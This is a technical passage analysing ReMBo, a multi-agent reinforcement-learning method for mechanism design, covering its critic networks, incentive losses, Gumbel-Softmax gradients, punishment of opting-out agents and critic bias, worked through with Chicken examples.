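The actor-critic version of ReMBo pairs its critics with actors, which are networks that choose actions. It builds on the multi-agent algorithm MADDPG, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, and adds refinements from TD3, a later single-agent algorithm. The combination, MA-TD3, uses eight kinds of network.

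| Network | What it outputs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism for $n$ agents, $\mathcal{M}^n$ | An action for every agent, from the state and all reported types | Advice when everyone takes part |
| Mechanism for $n-1$ agents, $\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}$ | An action for everyone except $i$, from the state and their types | Advice when $i$ stays out |
| Opt-out deviator, $\pi'_i$ | An action for $i$, from the state and its own type | The outsider's best behaviour |
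| Welfare critic, $Q^n$ | Future reward of all agents together | Training $\mathcal{M}^n$ |
| Remaining agents' critic, $Q^{n-1}_{-i}$ | Future reward of everyone except $i$ | Training $\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}$ |
| Opt-out critic, $Q^{n-1}_i$ | Future reward of $i$ after staying out | Training $\pi'_i$ and calculating the IR loss |
| Deviation critic, $Q_i$ | Future reward of $i$ from each of its own actions while the others follow $\mathcal{M}^n$ | Calculating the IC loss |
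| Honest-value critic, $V_i$ | Future reward of $i$ when all are honest and obey | The comparison point for both incentive losses |

Each network also has a target copy, which changes more slowly and keeps the Bellman targets steady.

The table has no actor for an agent who reports a type and then disobeys, because ReMBo represents that deviator with the deviation critic alone. The agent has finitely many actions, so its deviation policy is to take the action with the highest estimated value in each state. ReMBo does not need a network for misreports either. ALGnet trained a misreporter because bids are continuous, but ReMBo has finitely many types and evaluates each one in its loss.

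### The losses for deviating and for staying out

For agent $i$, the IC loss, Equation 6 in the paper, is

$$\mathcal{L}^i_{IC}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_{\theta'_i}\sum_{a_i}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(Q_i\big(s,a_i,\mathcal{M}^n_{-i}(\theta'_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-V_i\big(s,\mathcal{M}^n(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big)\Big].$$

For each type the agent could report and each first action it could take, the formula takes what the agent would then earn and subtracts what it earns by being honest and obedient. The function ReLU replaces negative differences with zero, so the formula adds up only the positive ones.

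Chicken shows how this differs from the incentive gap. Under the first rule discussed earlier, when both players report that they are risk-averse, player 1 swerves and player 2 dares. Suppose both really are risk-averse and play a single round. Player 1 earns 1 by reporting truthfully and swerving, and would earn no more by daring after a truthful report. If it claims to be risk-taking, player 2 swerves, and player 1 earns 2 by swerving (a gain of 1) or 3 by daring (a gain of 2). Definition 2 takes the largest gain, which is 2, while Equation 6 adds the two gains to get 3.

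The sum is zero exactly when no deviation is profitable, and otherwise it is at least as large as the biggest gain. A small loss therefore guarantees a small gap if the critics are accurate. But a mechanism with a lower loss can still have a larger gap. For example, a mechanism with one profitable deviation that gains 2 has a lower loss than a mechanism with three that gain 1 each, but its gap is twice as large.

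Adding over actions matters less in long games, because $Q_i$ assumes the best play after the first action. If Chicken went on forever with the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the liar would gain 200 by always daring and 199 by swerving once and then always daring. The two actions contribute almost equally, so the sum is roughly the true gain multiplied by the number of actions. Adding over misreports can still distort the ranking, because some lies may gain far more than others.

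Training can lower this loss by making honesty more rewarding or by changing the advice the mechanism gives the others after a lie. Because the mechanism cannot distinguish a lie from an honest report of the same type, changing the advice that follows a false claim of being risk-taking also changes the advice that follows a true one.

The IR loss, Equation 7, has the same form but leaves out the sum over misreports, since an agent who stays out reports nothing:

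$$\mathcal{L}^i_{IR}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_{a_i}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(Q^{n-1}_i\big(s,a_i,\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}(\theta_{-i}),\theta\big)-V_i\big(s,\mathcal{M}^n(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big)\Big].$$

This loss reaches zero once an agent gains nothing by staying out. The Lagrangian objective would continue to reward the designer for making outsiders worse off beyond that point.

### Getting gradients through discrete advice

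To reduce these losses, training must compute how a small change in the mechanism's weights would affect them. The weights affect the losses through the recommended actions, which the critics take as inputs. ReMBo encodes each action as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1, so Chicken is $(1,0)$ and Dare is $(0,1)$. Each critic is a smooth function of these numbers, so it has a gradient with respect to them. But the mechanism's network outputs probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, from which the algorithm picks one action, and this step has no useful gradient.

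ReMBo gets round this with a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Let $p_k$ be the probability of action $k$, and let $g_k$ be random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Picking the action with the highest $\log p_k+g_k$ selects each action with exactly its probability $p_k$. The Gumbel-Softmax replaces that hard pick with a smooth one,

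$$y_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls the smoothing. As $\tau$ approaches zero, $y$ approaches a one-hot vector. The "straight-through" version uses both picks. The critic receives the hard choice when the algorithm calculates the loss, and the algorithm uses the slope of the smooth $y$ when it calculates the gradient.

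Suppose that, with the noise included, Chicken's score leads Dare's by 0.6. The critic receives $(1,0)$, but at temperature 1 the smooth vector is about $(0.65,0.35)$. Its first entry changes at a rate of $y_1(1-y_1)/\tau=0.23$ with respect to the lead, so if Dare would lower the loss, the gradient can push the mechanism towards Dare. At temperature 0.1, the rate is only 0.025 for the same lead but 2.5 when the actions are tied, so most samples have little effect and a few have a very large one. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off in which a lower temperature reduces the gradient's bias but increases its variance.

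The bias arises because the gradient depends on the critic's values for blends of actions that no agent can play. Training uses only one-hot actions, so the critic's slope at $(1,0)$ may not reflect how much better or worse Dare would be.

ReMBo uses the Gumbel-Softmax estimator with temperature 1 in every experiment, which may not be the best choice. In *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) compared that setting with four alternatives on nine cooperative grid tasks. The choice made little difference on easy tasks. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, an estimator that replaces the random noise with fixed adjustments raised the best return from 2.68 to 4.16, and lowering the temperature helped on several of the harder tasks. None of these tasks involved incentive losses, but both of ReMBo's incentive losses reach its mechanism through the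 Gumbel-Softmax, so a better estimator might leave smaller gaps.

### One pass of training

At the start of each simulated game, the simulator draws a type for every agent and a starting state. Algorithm 1, the actor-critic version, then repeats these steps at every moment of play:

1. The mechanism for $n$ agents chooses everyone's actions from the state and the types. With some probability, the algorithm substitutes random actions in order to explore.
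2. The simulator carries out the actions, and the algorithm stores the state, actions, rewards and next state in a memory called the replay buffer.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch of 16 or 32 stored transitions.
4. It updates the two critics for the case where an agent stays out, one for the outsider and one for the remaining agents.
5. It updates the opt-out deviator to earn more for itself, and the mechanism for $n-1$ agents to earn more for the remaining agents in total.
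6. It updates the welfare critic, the deviation critic and the honest-value critic.
7. It updates both mechanisms to reduce the combined loss.
8. It moves each target network 1% of the way towards the current version.

MA-TD3 updates the actors once for every five critic updates, which gives the critics some time to adjust to the changing mechanism.

All the networks learn from one shared replay buffer, even though the policies that filled it have since changed. Lowe and colleagues explain that old transitions remain valid samples of the game because, given the state and every agent's action, the probability of the next state does not depend on which policies chose those actions. Later events do depend on the current policies, so the algorithm uses recent networks to calculate the Bellman target. A transition recorded while the agents were obeying can therefore also help train the critic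 of an agent who disobeys.

Guresti and colleagues suggest that sharing the buffer also improves exploration, because the buffer comes to include trajectories from the parts of the algorithm that learn deviations. The published pseudocode does not show how that would happen. It collects data only by running the mechanism for $n$ agents with random exploration. It never runs the opt-out deviator against the mechanism for $n-1$ agents, so the states that such play would reach enter the buffer only by chance.

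In Algorithm 2, the Q-learning version, one network scores the possible actions and the mechanism recommends those with the highest scores, so there are no actors. The mechanism for $n-1$ agents and the opt-out deviator work the same way. Guresti and colleagues try two variants. DQN-T applies deep Q-learning to the agents' total reward. VDN splits the team's value into one part per agent so that the algorithm can find each agent's best action separately.

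In this version, the combined loss acts directly on the scoring network. $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ trains the scores to predict welfare accurately, while the incentive losses shift them so that the top-scoring advice leaves agents less to gain from deviating. As a result, the final scores are not pure estimates of welfare. The loss weights are also harder to interpret, because $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ now measures prediction error instead of lost welfare.

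### Why ReMBo does not solve for best responses

An exact IC loss would require the agent's true best response after each possible report. With 15 drivers and two destinations, this means solving 30 separate reinforcement learning problems for a single combination of types, and the solutions become outdated whenever the mechanism changes. Guresti and colleagues instead update the critics gradually alongside the mechanism.

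This saving means giving up a guarantee. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) studies leaders who, like a mechanism designer, commit to a policy before followers respond. It proves that the leader's best policy is a true equilibrium if training evaluates every candidate against the followers' actual best response, and points out that methods that stop training the followers early lose this guarantee. The same concern applies to ReMBo, because training may favour a mechanism that only appears hard to exploit if the deviation critic has not yet adapted to the latest mechanism.

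The standard method of differentiating through a best response requires inverting a large matrix of second derivatives, which *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) describes as often impractical to do at each iteration. The designer needs this calculation when its objective depends on how the followers behave, but not for the incentive gap, which depends only on how much a deviator can earn. At a best response, small changes in the deviator's own behaviour have no first-order effect on its earnings, so the designer can hold the deviation fixed and differentiate only with respect to the mechanism. This result, the envelope theorem, explains why a critic can be enough.

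Wei and colleagues use a related idea for a leader who pays followers to change their behaviour. They constrain the difference between what a follower earns and the most it could earn, and their algorithm needs only first derivatives. For ReMBo, the argument holds only if the deviation critic is accurate in the states a deviator would reach, and the buffer may have the least data for those states.

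Other researchers keep the best response but reduce the computation needed to find it. Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues (2022), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, train a follower on many different leader policies so that it can respond to a new one using a small set of queries, without retraining. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, start with a network already trained to predict the equilibria of one-shot games, and pass gradients through it to train the designer's network. They handle games with up to 16 actions per player, but writing a dynamic game in one-shot form turns every policy into an action, and even a small dynamic game can have tens of thousands of policies.

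### Punishing the agent who leaves

The mechanism for $n-1$ agents can influence an outsider only through the actions it selects for the other agents. Step 5 of training adjusts its policies to benefit those remaining agents, and step 7 adjusts them again to make leaving less profitable. Harsh policies do no harm when everybody takes part, because the network for $n-1$ agents is not used then.

If the critics are accurate, training should settle near the mildest punishment that deters leaving, although Guresti and colleagues say that the mechanism learns to "maximally punish" the outsider. Once an agent no longer gains by leaving, $\mathcal{L}_{IR}$ is zero, and only the update that benefits the remaining agents still changes the mechanism.

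In Chicken, the punishment is to dare. A risk-averse punisher regrets daring if the outsider is risk-taking, because the punisher then earns 0 instead of 1. The plan is therefore not subgame perfect, which would require every agent's plan to remain its best choice at every point in the game, including points reached only after a deviation.

The threat is unnecessary in this case. Under the first rule, a risk-taking player who meets a risk-averse one already earns 3 by taking part, the highest payoff in the game, so it has no reason to leave. The threat is meant to deter risk-averse players from leaving, since they may earn only 1 by taking part and could earn 3 outside if their opponent swerves. It is credible against them because a risk-averse player who leaves will swerve when the punisher dares, and the punisher then earns 3. The difficulty arises because the punisher must use the same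 policy against both types.

A more flexible punisher might not do better. If it swerved for good once it saw the outsider dare, a risk-averse outsider could dare as well, losing 1 in the first round and earning 3 instead of 1 in every later round. A policy that never gives way removes this temptation, so the punisher benefits from being unable to change its policy.

ReMBo's policies have this rigidity if, as Guresti and colleagues argue, their code is hard to change during play. The argument is convincing when the designer's software controls the agents' actions. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train a mediator with this control in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agents choose whether to let it act for them, and those who agree cannot deviate. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates if both players commit and defects against anyone who refuses,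 who then gets 0 instead of 2. This punishment is also credible in itself, since defecting is the best reply to a defector. ReMBo is a weaker kind of mediator that only recommends actions, which Ivanov and colleagues mention as a possible new direction.

The argument from code is hard to reconcile with Definition 2, because ReMBo only recommends policies and the definition lets any agent replace its recommended policy with any other. An agent that can disobey in normal play can also disobey to avoid carrying out a costly punishment. The mechanism publishes its policies before play begins, so a reluctant punisher has as long to prepare as any other deviator, and in Chicken it only has to change one action. Guresti and colleagues use the comparison of drivers who follow a navigation app, and those drivers have no code to rewrite. If the software is locked, as it might be in a fleet of driverless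 cars, the threat of punishment is believable, but the cars also cannot disobey in normal play, so they can deviate only by lying or staying out.

Punishment can also backfire when agents are still learning whether to take part. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021) simulated a mediator that uses the agents who delegate to it to punish those who do not. It did well in random games with two players and two actions, but did worse as the number of players or actions grew. The agents rarely all delegated at once, so those who did kept lowering their own payoffs by punishing the rest, and in games with many actions very few agents delegated. ReMBo avoids this problem during training because its agents are simulated, but a real routing app would face it from the first day. The app would also have many non-users at once,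 and ReMBo provides no advice for when two or more agents stay out.

McAleer and colleagues propose an alternative without punishment. Each agent submits the action it would take on its own, and the mediator changes the actions of those who delegate only if none of them ends up worse off. In a simulated dilemma played over many steps, reinforcement learning agents always chose to delegate to the mediator. ReMBo could not adopt this approach directly, because its agents submit types instead of actions and can ignore the advice. Guresti and colleagues leave to future work the design of punishments that the punishers would themselves want to carry out.

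## Critic losses for truthful and deviating agents of each type

ReMBo's IC loss is the difference between two critics' estimates of what an agent earns, $Q_i$ if it deviates and $V_i$ if it is honest and obedient. The penalty on the mechanism is therefore only as accurate as the critics. Both critics train on the same records of play and differ mainly in how agent $i$ is assumed to act next.

### What each critic predicts

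Suppose the agents take actions $a$ in state $s$ and everyone then follows the advice for the true types $\theta$. Agent $i$'s expected reward satisfies

$$V_i(s,a,\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_i+\gamma\,V_i\big(s',\mathcal{M}^n(s',\theta),\theta_i\big)\big].$$

Despite the letter $V$, this function takes an action for every agent as input. Inserting the recommended actions gives the value of honesty. A deviating agent chooses its own best action at every later step while the others follow the mechanism, so its value satisfies

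$$Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i},\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_i+\gamma\max_{a'_i}Q_i\big(s',a'_i,\mathcal{M}^n_{-i}(s',\theta),\theta_i\big)\big].$$

To train a critic, the algorithm takes a stored transition and computes the expression inside the brackets, using the critic's own slower-moving copy (marked with a bar) for the next step. The result is the Bellman target $y$, and the loss is the average squared distance from it. Equation 8 in the appendix by Guresti and colleagues is the loss for the deviation critic, and Equation 9 is the loss for the honest-value critic:

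$$\mathcal{L}_Q=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_i+\gamma\max_{a'_i}\bar Q_i(s',a'_i,\mathcal{M}^n_{-i},\theta_i)-Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i},\theta_i)\big)^2\Big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_i+\gamma\,\bar V_i(s',\mathcal{M}^n,\theta_i)-V_i(s,a,\theta_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

Training with squared error lets a critic learn the expectation of $y$ from samples, without the transition probabilities. For any guess $q$, $\mathbb{E}[(y-q)^2]=(q-\mathbb{E}[y])^2+\mathrm{Var}(y)$. The variance does not depend on $q$, so the expected squared error is smallest when $q=\mathbb{E}[y]$.

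The formulas above correct a misprint in Equations 8 and 9, which evaluate the next step at the current state $s$ instead of the next state $s'$. The main text has $s'$ in both places.

Both critics take the agent's true type as an input because the type determines the reward. For example, when both players dare in Chicken, a risk-averse (RA) player earns 0 and a risk-taking (RT) player earns 1. This input also means one network can cover all types.

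The symmetric rule for Chicken, introduced earlier, assigns "swerve" to every RA player and "dare" to every RT player. The asymmetric rule is the same except when both players are RA, in which case it assigns "swerve" to player 1 and "dare" to player 2. All the examples below assume two RA players, a game that never ends and a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward of 1 in every round has a discounted total of 10.

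Under the symmetric rule, an honest player earns 2 a round, for a discounted total of 20. Daring once and then obeying is worth $3+0.9\times20=21$, so the honest-value critic should learn 21 for daring. The deviation critic should learn 30, because the player can keep daring. The player therefore gains 10 by disobeying, but an algorithm that used the honest-value critic for both values would find a gain of only 1.

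### One set of transitions for every critic

ReMBo's replay buffer holds up to 20,000 transitions for the matrix games and a million for the others. To keep the Bellman targets steady, ReMBo uses target networks that move 1% of the way toward the critics at each update. If a critic stopped changing, its target network would cover half the remaining distance to it in about 69 updates. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead copies the whole network every 7,500 updates.

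Each critic's target combines the recorded transition with that critic's own assumption about what happens next. The table shows the targets for one round in which player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, under the symmetric rule and with accurate estimates of the next step. Player 1 is the outsider, and the mechanism punishes an outsider by telling player 2 to dare. The appendix gives no formulas for the last three critics, so their rows are based on the inputs listed in Algorithm 1.

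| Critic | Reward used | Player 1's next action | Player 2's next action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-value | Player 1's, 3 | Advice: swerve | Advice: swerve | $3+0.9\times20=21$ |
| Deviation | Player 1's, 3 | Own best: dare | Advice: swerve | $3+0.9\times30=30$ |
| Opt-out | Player 1's, 3 | Outsider's policy: swerve | Punishment: dare | $3+0.9\times10=12$ |
| Remaining agents' | Player 2's, 1 | Outsider's policy: swerve | Punishment: dare | $1+0.9\times30=28$ |
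| Welfare | Both, 4 | Advice: swerve | Advice: swerve | $4+0.9\times40=40$ |

Separate critics are needed for an agent that stays out, because the other agents then follow a different mechanism. The same first round is worth 30 to a disobedient participant and 12 to an outsider, and one function of the state, actions and type cannot output both values.

All five critics can learn from the transitions because each critic takes every agent's action as input. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) studies critics that take only their own agent's action, for which old transitions go out of date as the other agents change their policies. One of its remedies is to weight each old transition by how likely the other agents' actions are under their current policies, relative to how likely they were when recorded. This would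 work poorly for ReMBo because its policies are deterministic, so the weight would be zero for any transition in which another agent's action differs from the current advice.

### How the lie drops out of the target

Equation 6 tests a lie $\theta'_i$ by giving the deviation critic the actions $\mathcal{M}^n_{-i}(\theta'_i,\theta_{-i})$, which the other agents take right after the false report. The critic's estimate of what follows depends on its training with Equation 8, where the misreport does not appear. The main text computes the others' next actions from the true types $\theta$, while the appendix computes them from $\theta_{-i}$ and omits agent $i$'s report. Taken literally, the equations let the lie influence the others for only one step, after which they act as if agent $i$ had told the truth. But agents in ReMBo report only once, before play begins, so a lie should influence the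 others for the whole game.

This interpretation is based on the equations in the May 2025 paper. The code may carry the misreport forward even though the notation does not show it.

The difference is large in Chicken. Under the asymmetric rule, an honest player 1 swerves against a player who dares, which is worth 10. If player 1 claims to be RT, player 2 swerves in every round. Player 1 can then dare every time, which is worth 30, so the lie gains 20. With the printed target, player 2 swerves once and then goes back to daring, so the critic learns

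$$3+0.9\times10=12,$$

and the measured gain is 2. In a repeated game like this one, the printed target captures a single round's gain, while the true gain is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Guresti and colleagues use, the true gain would be 200 and the measured gain would still be 2.

In games with changing states, the error can make the penalty too small or too large. Suppose a false destination lowers a driver's reward by 1 at the first junction but makes the others leave room later, which raises it by 4. The lie gains the driver 3 before discounting. With the printed target, the others stop leaving room after the first junction, so the critic's estimate includes only the loss of 1, which ReLU turns into a penalty of zero. Conversely, a lie that helps at first and hurts later can attract a penalty even if it leaves the driver worse off overall.

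The printed target would make more sense if agents reported their types in every period. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) studies mechanisms of that kind. It considers one-period deviations, in which an agent lies once, chooses its best action after the lie and then returns to honesty and obedience. It proves that if no such deviation benefits an agent at any point, longer deviations don't either, provided that the game is finite or distant rewards are negligible. In Chicken, the figure of 12 is the value of a one-period deviation. It correctly shows that lying benefits the agent, but not how much the agent could gain by lying repeatedly. ReMBo needs that amount because it uses the size of the gain as a penalty.

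The penalty for staying out doesn't have this problem. An outsider reports nothing, and the opt-out critic's target uses the policies for $n-1$ agents at every step. If the code matches the printed equations, ReMBo counts the gain from staying out over the whole game but the gain from lying over only one step. Guresti and colleagues weight the two losses equally, so training would then favour deterring agents from staying out over deterring them from lying.

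### Adding the misreport and the others' types

The repair is to make the misreport an input to the critic and keep it in the target:

$$y=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'_i}\bar Q_i\big(s',a'_i,\mathcal{M}^n_{-i}(s',\theta'_i,\theta_{-i});\,\theta_i,\theta'_i,\theta_{-i}\big).$$

In Chicken, the value $x$ of lying and then always daring now satisfies $x=3+0.9x$, so $x=30$ and the measured gain is 20. The misreport has to be an input to both the mechanism and the critic. If only the mechanism received it, the critic would have different targets for different lies but no input to distinguish them, so it would learn their average. Tian also defines the value of a false report as a function of both the true type, which determines what outcomes are worth to the agent, and the report, which determines how the mechanism responds.

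The fix needs no new games. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced a similar idea for agents that pursue goals. A goal affects an agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them, so an algorithm can replay old experience as if the agent had been pursuing another goal. Similarly, a misreport affects only which actions the others take. For each stored transition, the algorithm can draw any $\theta'_i$, use the current mechanism to determine what the others would do next after that report, and compute the target. The reward stays the same because it depends on the true type. Relabelling a goal takes more information because the algorithm must be able to calculate the reward for the new goal, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out.

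The repaired critic takes the other agents' types $\theta_{-i}$ as input because they help determine what those agents will do later. Current actions may not reveal this, since exploration makes some of them random. For example, suppose an RA player 1 claims to be RT under the asymmetric rule. An RA opponent will swerve in every round, which makes the lie worth 30, and an RT opponent will dare in every round, which makes it worth 10. If the critic does not take the opponent's type as an input, and the buffer pairs each type with each action equally often, the critic learns a value of 21 when the opponent swerves and 19 when it dares. Honesty is worth 10, so the lie appears to gain 11 against an RA opponent and 9 against an RT one, whereas the true gains are 20 and 0.

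The average gain is correct in this example but not in general. If the lie lost money against RT opponents, Definition 2 would count the gain against them as zero, because a player who knew the opponent's type would tell the truth, whereas an averaging critic would subtract the loss. Averaging is right under the standard definition, where agents don't know each other's types, but then the present step must also be averaged before the agent chooses its lie. Equation 6 uses the opponents' actual actions for the present step, so a critic without their types would match neither definition.

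The printed formulas for $Q_i$ and $V_i$ list only the agent's own type, but the appendix describes networks that receive all the agents' types, so the code probably uses all of them. Adding the other agents' true types would not solve the misreport problem, because the critic would still lack the false report.

Foerster and colleagues give a more general reason for these inputs. A critic's learning problem would stop shifting if the critic took the other agents' policies as input. Policy networks have far too many weights for that, so the critic instead receives a short "fingerprint" that identifies the period the data came from. In ReMBo, the reported types can partly replace this fingerprint. They completely determine the other agents' policies for a fixed mechanism, but they do not capture changes to the mechanism during training.

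### Adding up the gains or taking the largest

Definition 2 uses the largest gain an agent can make, while Equation 6 adds the positive gains over all reports and first actions. With the repaired critic, player 1 gains 20 under the asymmetric rule if it lies and dares at once. If it lies, swerves once and then always dares, it gains 19, since its return is $2+0.9\times30=29$. After an honest report, it gains nothing from either first action. The sum is therefore 39, and the largest gain is 20.

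The factor varies between mechanisms, as a comparison of the two rules shows. If it were about two for every mechanism, the designer could compensate by lowering the weight on the loss.

| Total for both players when both are RA | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain of each player, added | 20 + 0 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Equation 6 with the repaired target | 39 | 76 |
| Equation 6 with the printed target | 3 | 76 |

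The symmetric rule scores 76 because Equation 6 counts the same disobedience more than once. Whatever a player reports, its opponent swerves, so the player gains 10 by daring at once and 9 by swerving first. Equation 6 adds these gains for both possible reports and both players. It therefore counts a gain from simple disobedience once for each type, but counts a gain that requires one particular lie only once.

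The printed target makes the comparison far more lopsided. It measures the gain from disobedience correctly, because disobedience involves no lie, but it counts only a single round's gain from the lie under the asymmetric rule. Both rules produce the same total welfare, so the penalty alone would decide between them, and it makes the symmetric rule look about 25 times worse. Definition 2 applies to each player separately, and by that standard the symmetric rule is better because its largest individual gain is 10 instead of 20. Training with the printed target would therefore favour the asymmetric rule, which gives one player the stronger incentive to lie.

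The sum also changes the gradients. With $k$ profitable deviations, the gradient of the loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla Q^{(j)}-k\,\nabla V,$$

where $Q^{(j)}$ is the value of deviation $j$. The pressure to make honesty more rewarding is $k$ times as strong as with a true maximum. Incentives therefore weigh more heavily against welfare in games with many types and actions, and less heavily as deviations stop being profitable. An advantage is that training works against every profitable deviation at once. The gradient of a maximum responds only to the best one, and removing it may simply leave the agent with a second-best that is almost as good. Wei and colleagues avoid the multiplication by comparing each follower's value with its optimal value, which gives one difference per follower however many good alternatives there are.

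As a result, it's hard to interpret a reported "IC loss" without knowing which formula produced it. If the figure is a sum over $K$ combinations of report and action, the largest gain is between the figure divided by $K$ and the figure itself. In Chicken, where $K=4$, a sum of 39 means the largest gain is between 9.75 and 39. Guresti and colleagues say that they measure IC in the sense of Definition 2, which would be the maximum. In Chicken and Stag Hunt they search all policies by brute force, so critic errors could affect those mechanisms' training but not their scores. In the lane-changing and congestion games, the scores come from the final critics. A designer could train on the sum and still report the maximum, since both are computed from the same critic outputs.

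### Overestimated gains

Even with the right inputs and targets, a critic's estimates contain errors, and taking their maximum tends to select one that is too high. Nagarajan and colleagues explain this with an example in which several actions have the same true value. If any estimate is too high, so is the maximum, and the Bellman target passes the error back to earlier states.

If two actions are equally good and their value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the larger estimate exceeds the true value by $0.56\sigma$ on average. If this happened in every state, the errors would accumulate to $0.56\sigma\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is about $5\sigma$ at a discount factor of 0.9 and $56\sigma$ at 0.99. This is close to a worst case because one action is usually clearly better than the other.

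The deviation critic's target contains a maximum, unlike the honest-value critic's. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports an experiment that added zero-mean noise to the next-step values in both kinds of target. The version with a maximum learned faster but settled on values above the optimal ones. In ReMBo, such a bias would raise $Q_i$ without raising $V_i$ and make a sound mechanism appear exploitable. Equation 6 adds a separate bias. If all four deviations in Chicken exactly broke even and each estimated gain had an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the ReLU terms would add up to about $1.6\sigma$ on average instead of zero.

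The bias doesn't grow with the number of agents as long as the maximum is over only one agent's actions. When the maximum is over all agents' joint actions, *QSIM* (2026) shows that an upper bound on the bias grows with the square root of the number of agents, assuming normally distributed errors. For 30 drivers, this bound is about 5.5 times the bound for one. The joint case arises for the welfare scores in ReMBo's Q-learning version with team reward, because that version recommends the joint action with the highest score.

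A common remedy for overestimation is to choose the action with one network and evaluate it with another. In Double DQN, the second network is the target copy. Nagarajan and colleagues note that the two networks' errors remain correlated because one is a delayed version of the other. They instead train two critics, each of which evaluates the other's choices. On 57 Atari games, this reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and beat it in 47. The same separation could help with the incentive penalty if one critic picked the best deviation and another estimated its gain.

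ReMBo's actor-critic version uses clipped double Q-learning, which trains two critics and takes the lower estimate. Guresti and colleagues don't specify whether this applies to the deviation critic. If it does, the critic may underestimate the gain from deviating. For a safety check, this is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate can hide a profitable lie, while an overestimate sacrifices some welfare to an unnecessary precaution.

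### States that only a deviator reaches

A low critic loss is weak evidence that the measured gain is correct. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares the Bellman error, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, with the error in the value itself. At a discount factor of 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 can accompany an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The value error can be much larger because errors in the same direction largely cancel between the two sides of the equation. If a critic overestimates every value by 1, its Bellman error is only 0.01. The overestimation caused by taking a maximum is mostly in one direction, so it may barely raise the critic's loss.

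Missing data makes the problem worse. In an example by Fujimoto and colleagues, every reward is zero and the dataset contains one transition, from state $s_0$ to state $s_1$. If the critic assigns $s_0$ a value of 100 and $s_1$ a value of $100/\gamma$, these values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on that transition, yet both true values are zero. Training doesn't correct the error because the dataset has no transition out of $s_1$.

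States that only a deviator reaches can play the role of $s_1$ in ReMBo, because the buffer contains only games in which the agents follow the mechanism apart from random exploration. In the lane-changing game, exploration falls to a minimum of 15%. If this applied to each driver separately, a random choice between two lanes would go against the advice 7.5% of the time, and a driver would disobey at all three decision points in about 4 games out of 10,000. The critic needs data for each step of a deviation, but the steps can come from different games because it can link transitions across them.

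In the matrix games, exploration falls to zero. Under the asymmetric rule, the buffer would eventually contain no rounds in which an RA player 1 dares while player 2 swerves, although the gain of 20 depends on that outcome. Relabelling could help here too, because the same pair of actions occurs whenever player 1 really is RT and player 2 is RA. Since the designer knows the payoffs for every type, the algorithm could relabel player 1 as RA and recalculate the reward, but the published version does not do this.

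Minimising the Bellman error more aggressively would not help. Fujimoto and colleagues found that critics trained to minimise it directly had lower Bellman errors but less accurate values than critics trained towards targets from a fixed copy of the network, even with a million transitions from the policy under evaluation. ReMBo uses target networks, so it belongs to the more accurate group.

### A mechanism that changes during training

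Both critics' targets depend on the mechanism's advice, so every update to the mechanism makes the critics slightly out of date. Suppose the mechanism at first advises player 2 to dare whatever the reports are, and training then switches it to the asymmetric rule. Under the old rule, player 1 could do no better than swerve in every round, which is worth 10 after any report. Just after the switch, the repaired critic values lying and daring at $3+0.9\times10=12$. The printed target stays at 12, but the repaired critic's error shrinks by 10% with each full update. The measured gain takes about six updates to reach half its true value of 20. At a discount factor of 0.99, the error shrinks by only 1% per update, so this takes about 68 updates, even if the critic fits every target perfectly.

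New opportunities to lie therefore appear small at first, and the mechanism may change again before the critic has fully learned their value. The usual response is to let the inner problem learn faster than the outer one. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes such two-timescale methods, some with convergence guarantees. ReMBo's actor-critic version sets learning rates five to ten times higher for the critics than for the actors, but Guresti and colleagues do not prove that the critics keep up. After training, a designer can check this by freezing the mechanism and training a new deviator against it.

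## What joint training achieved in five games

Guresti and colleagues tested ReMBo in five games. Two are small enough to work through by hand. The other three are simplified traffic problems with 10 to 30 drivers, where nobody could check the advice case by case.

### The games and the learners

| Game | Agents | Private type | What the mechanism recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Chicken | 2 | Risk-averse or risk-taking | Swerve or dare |
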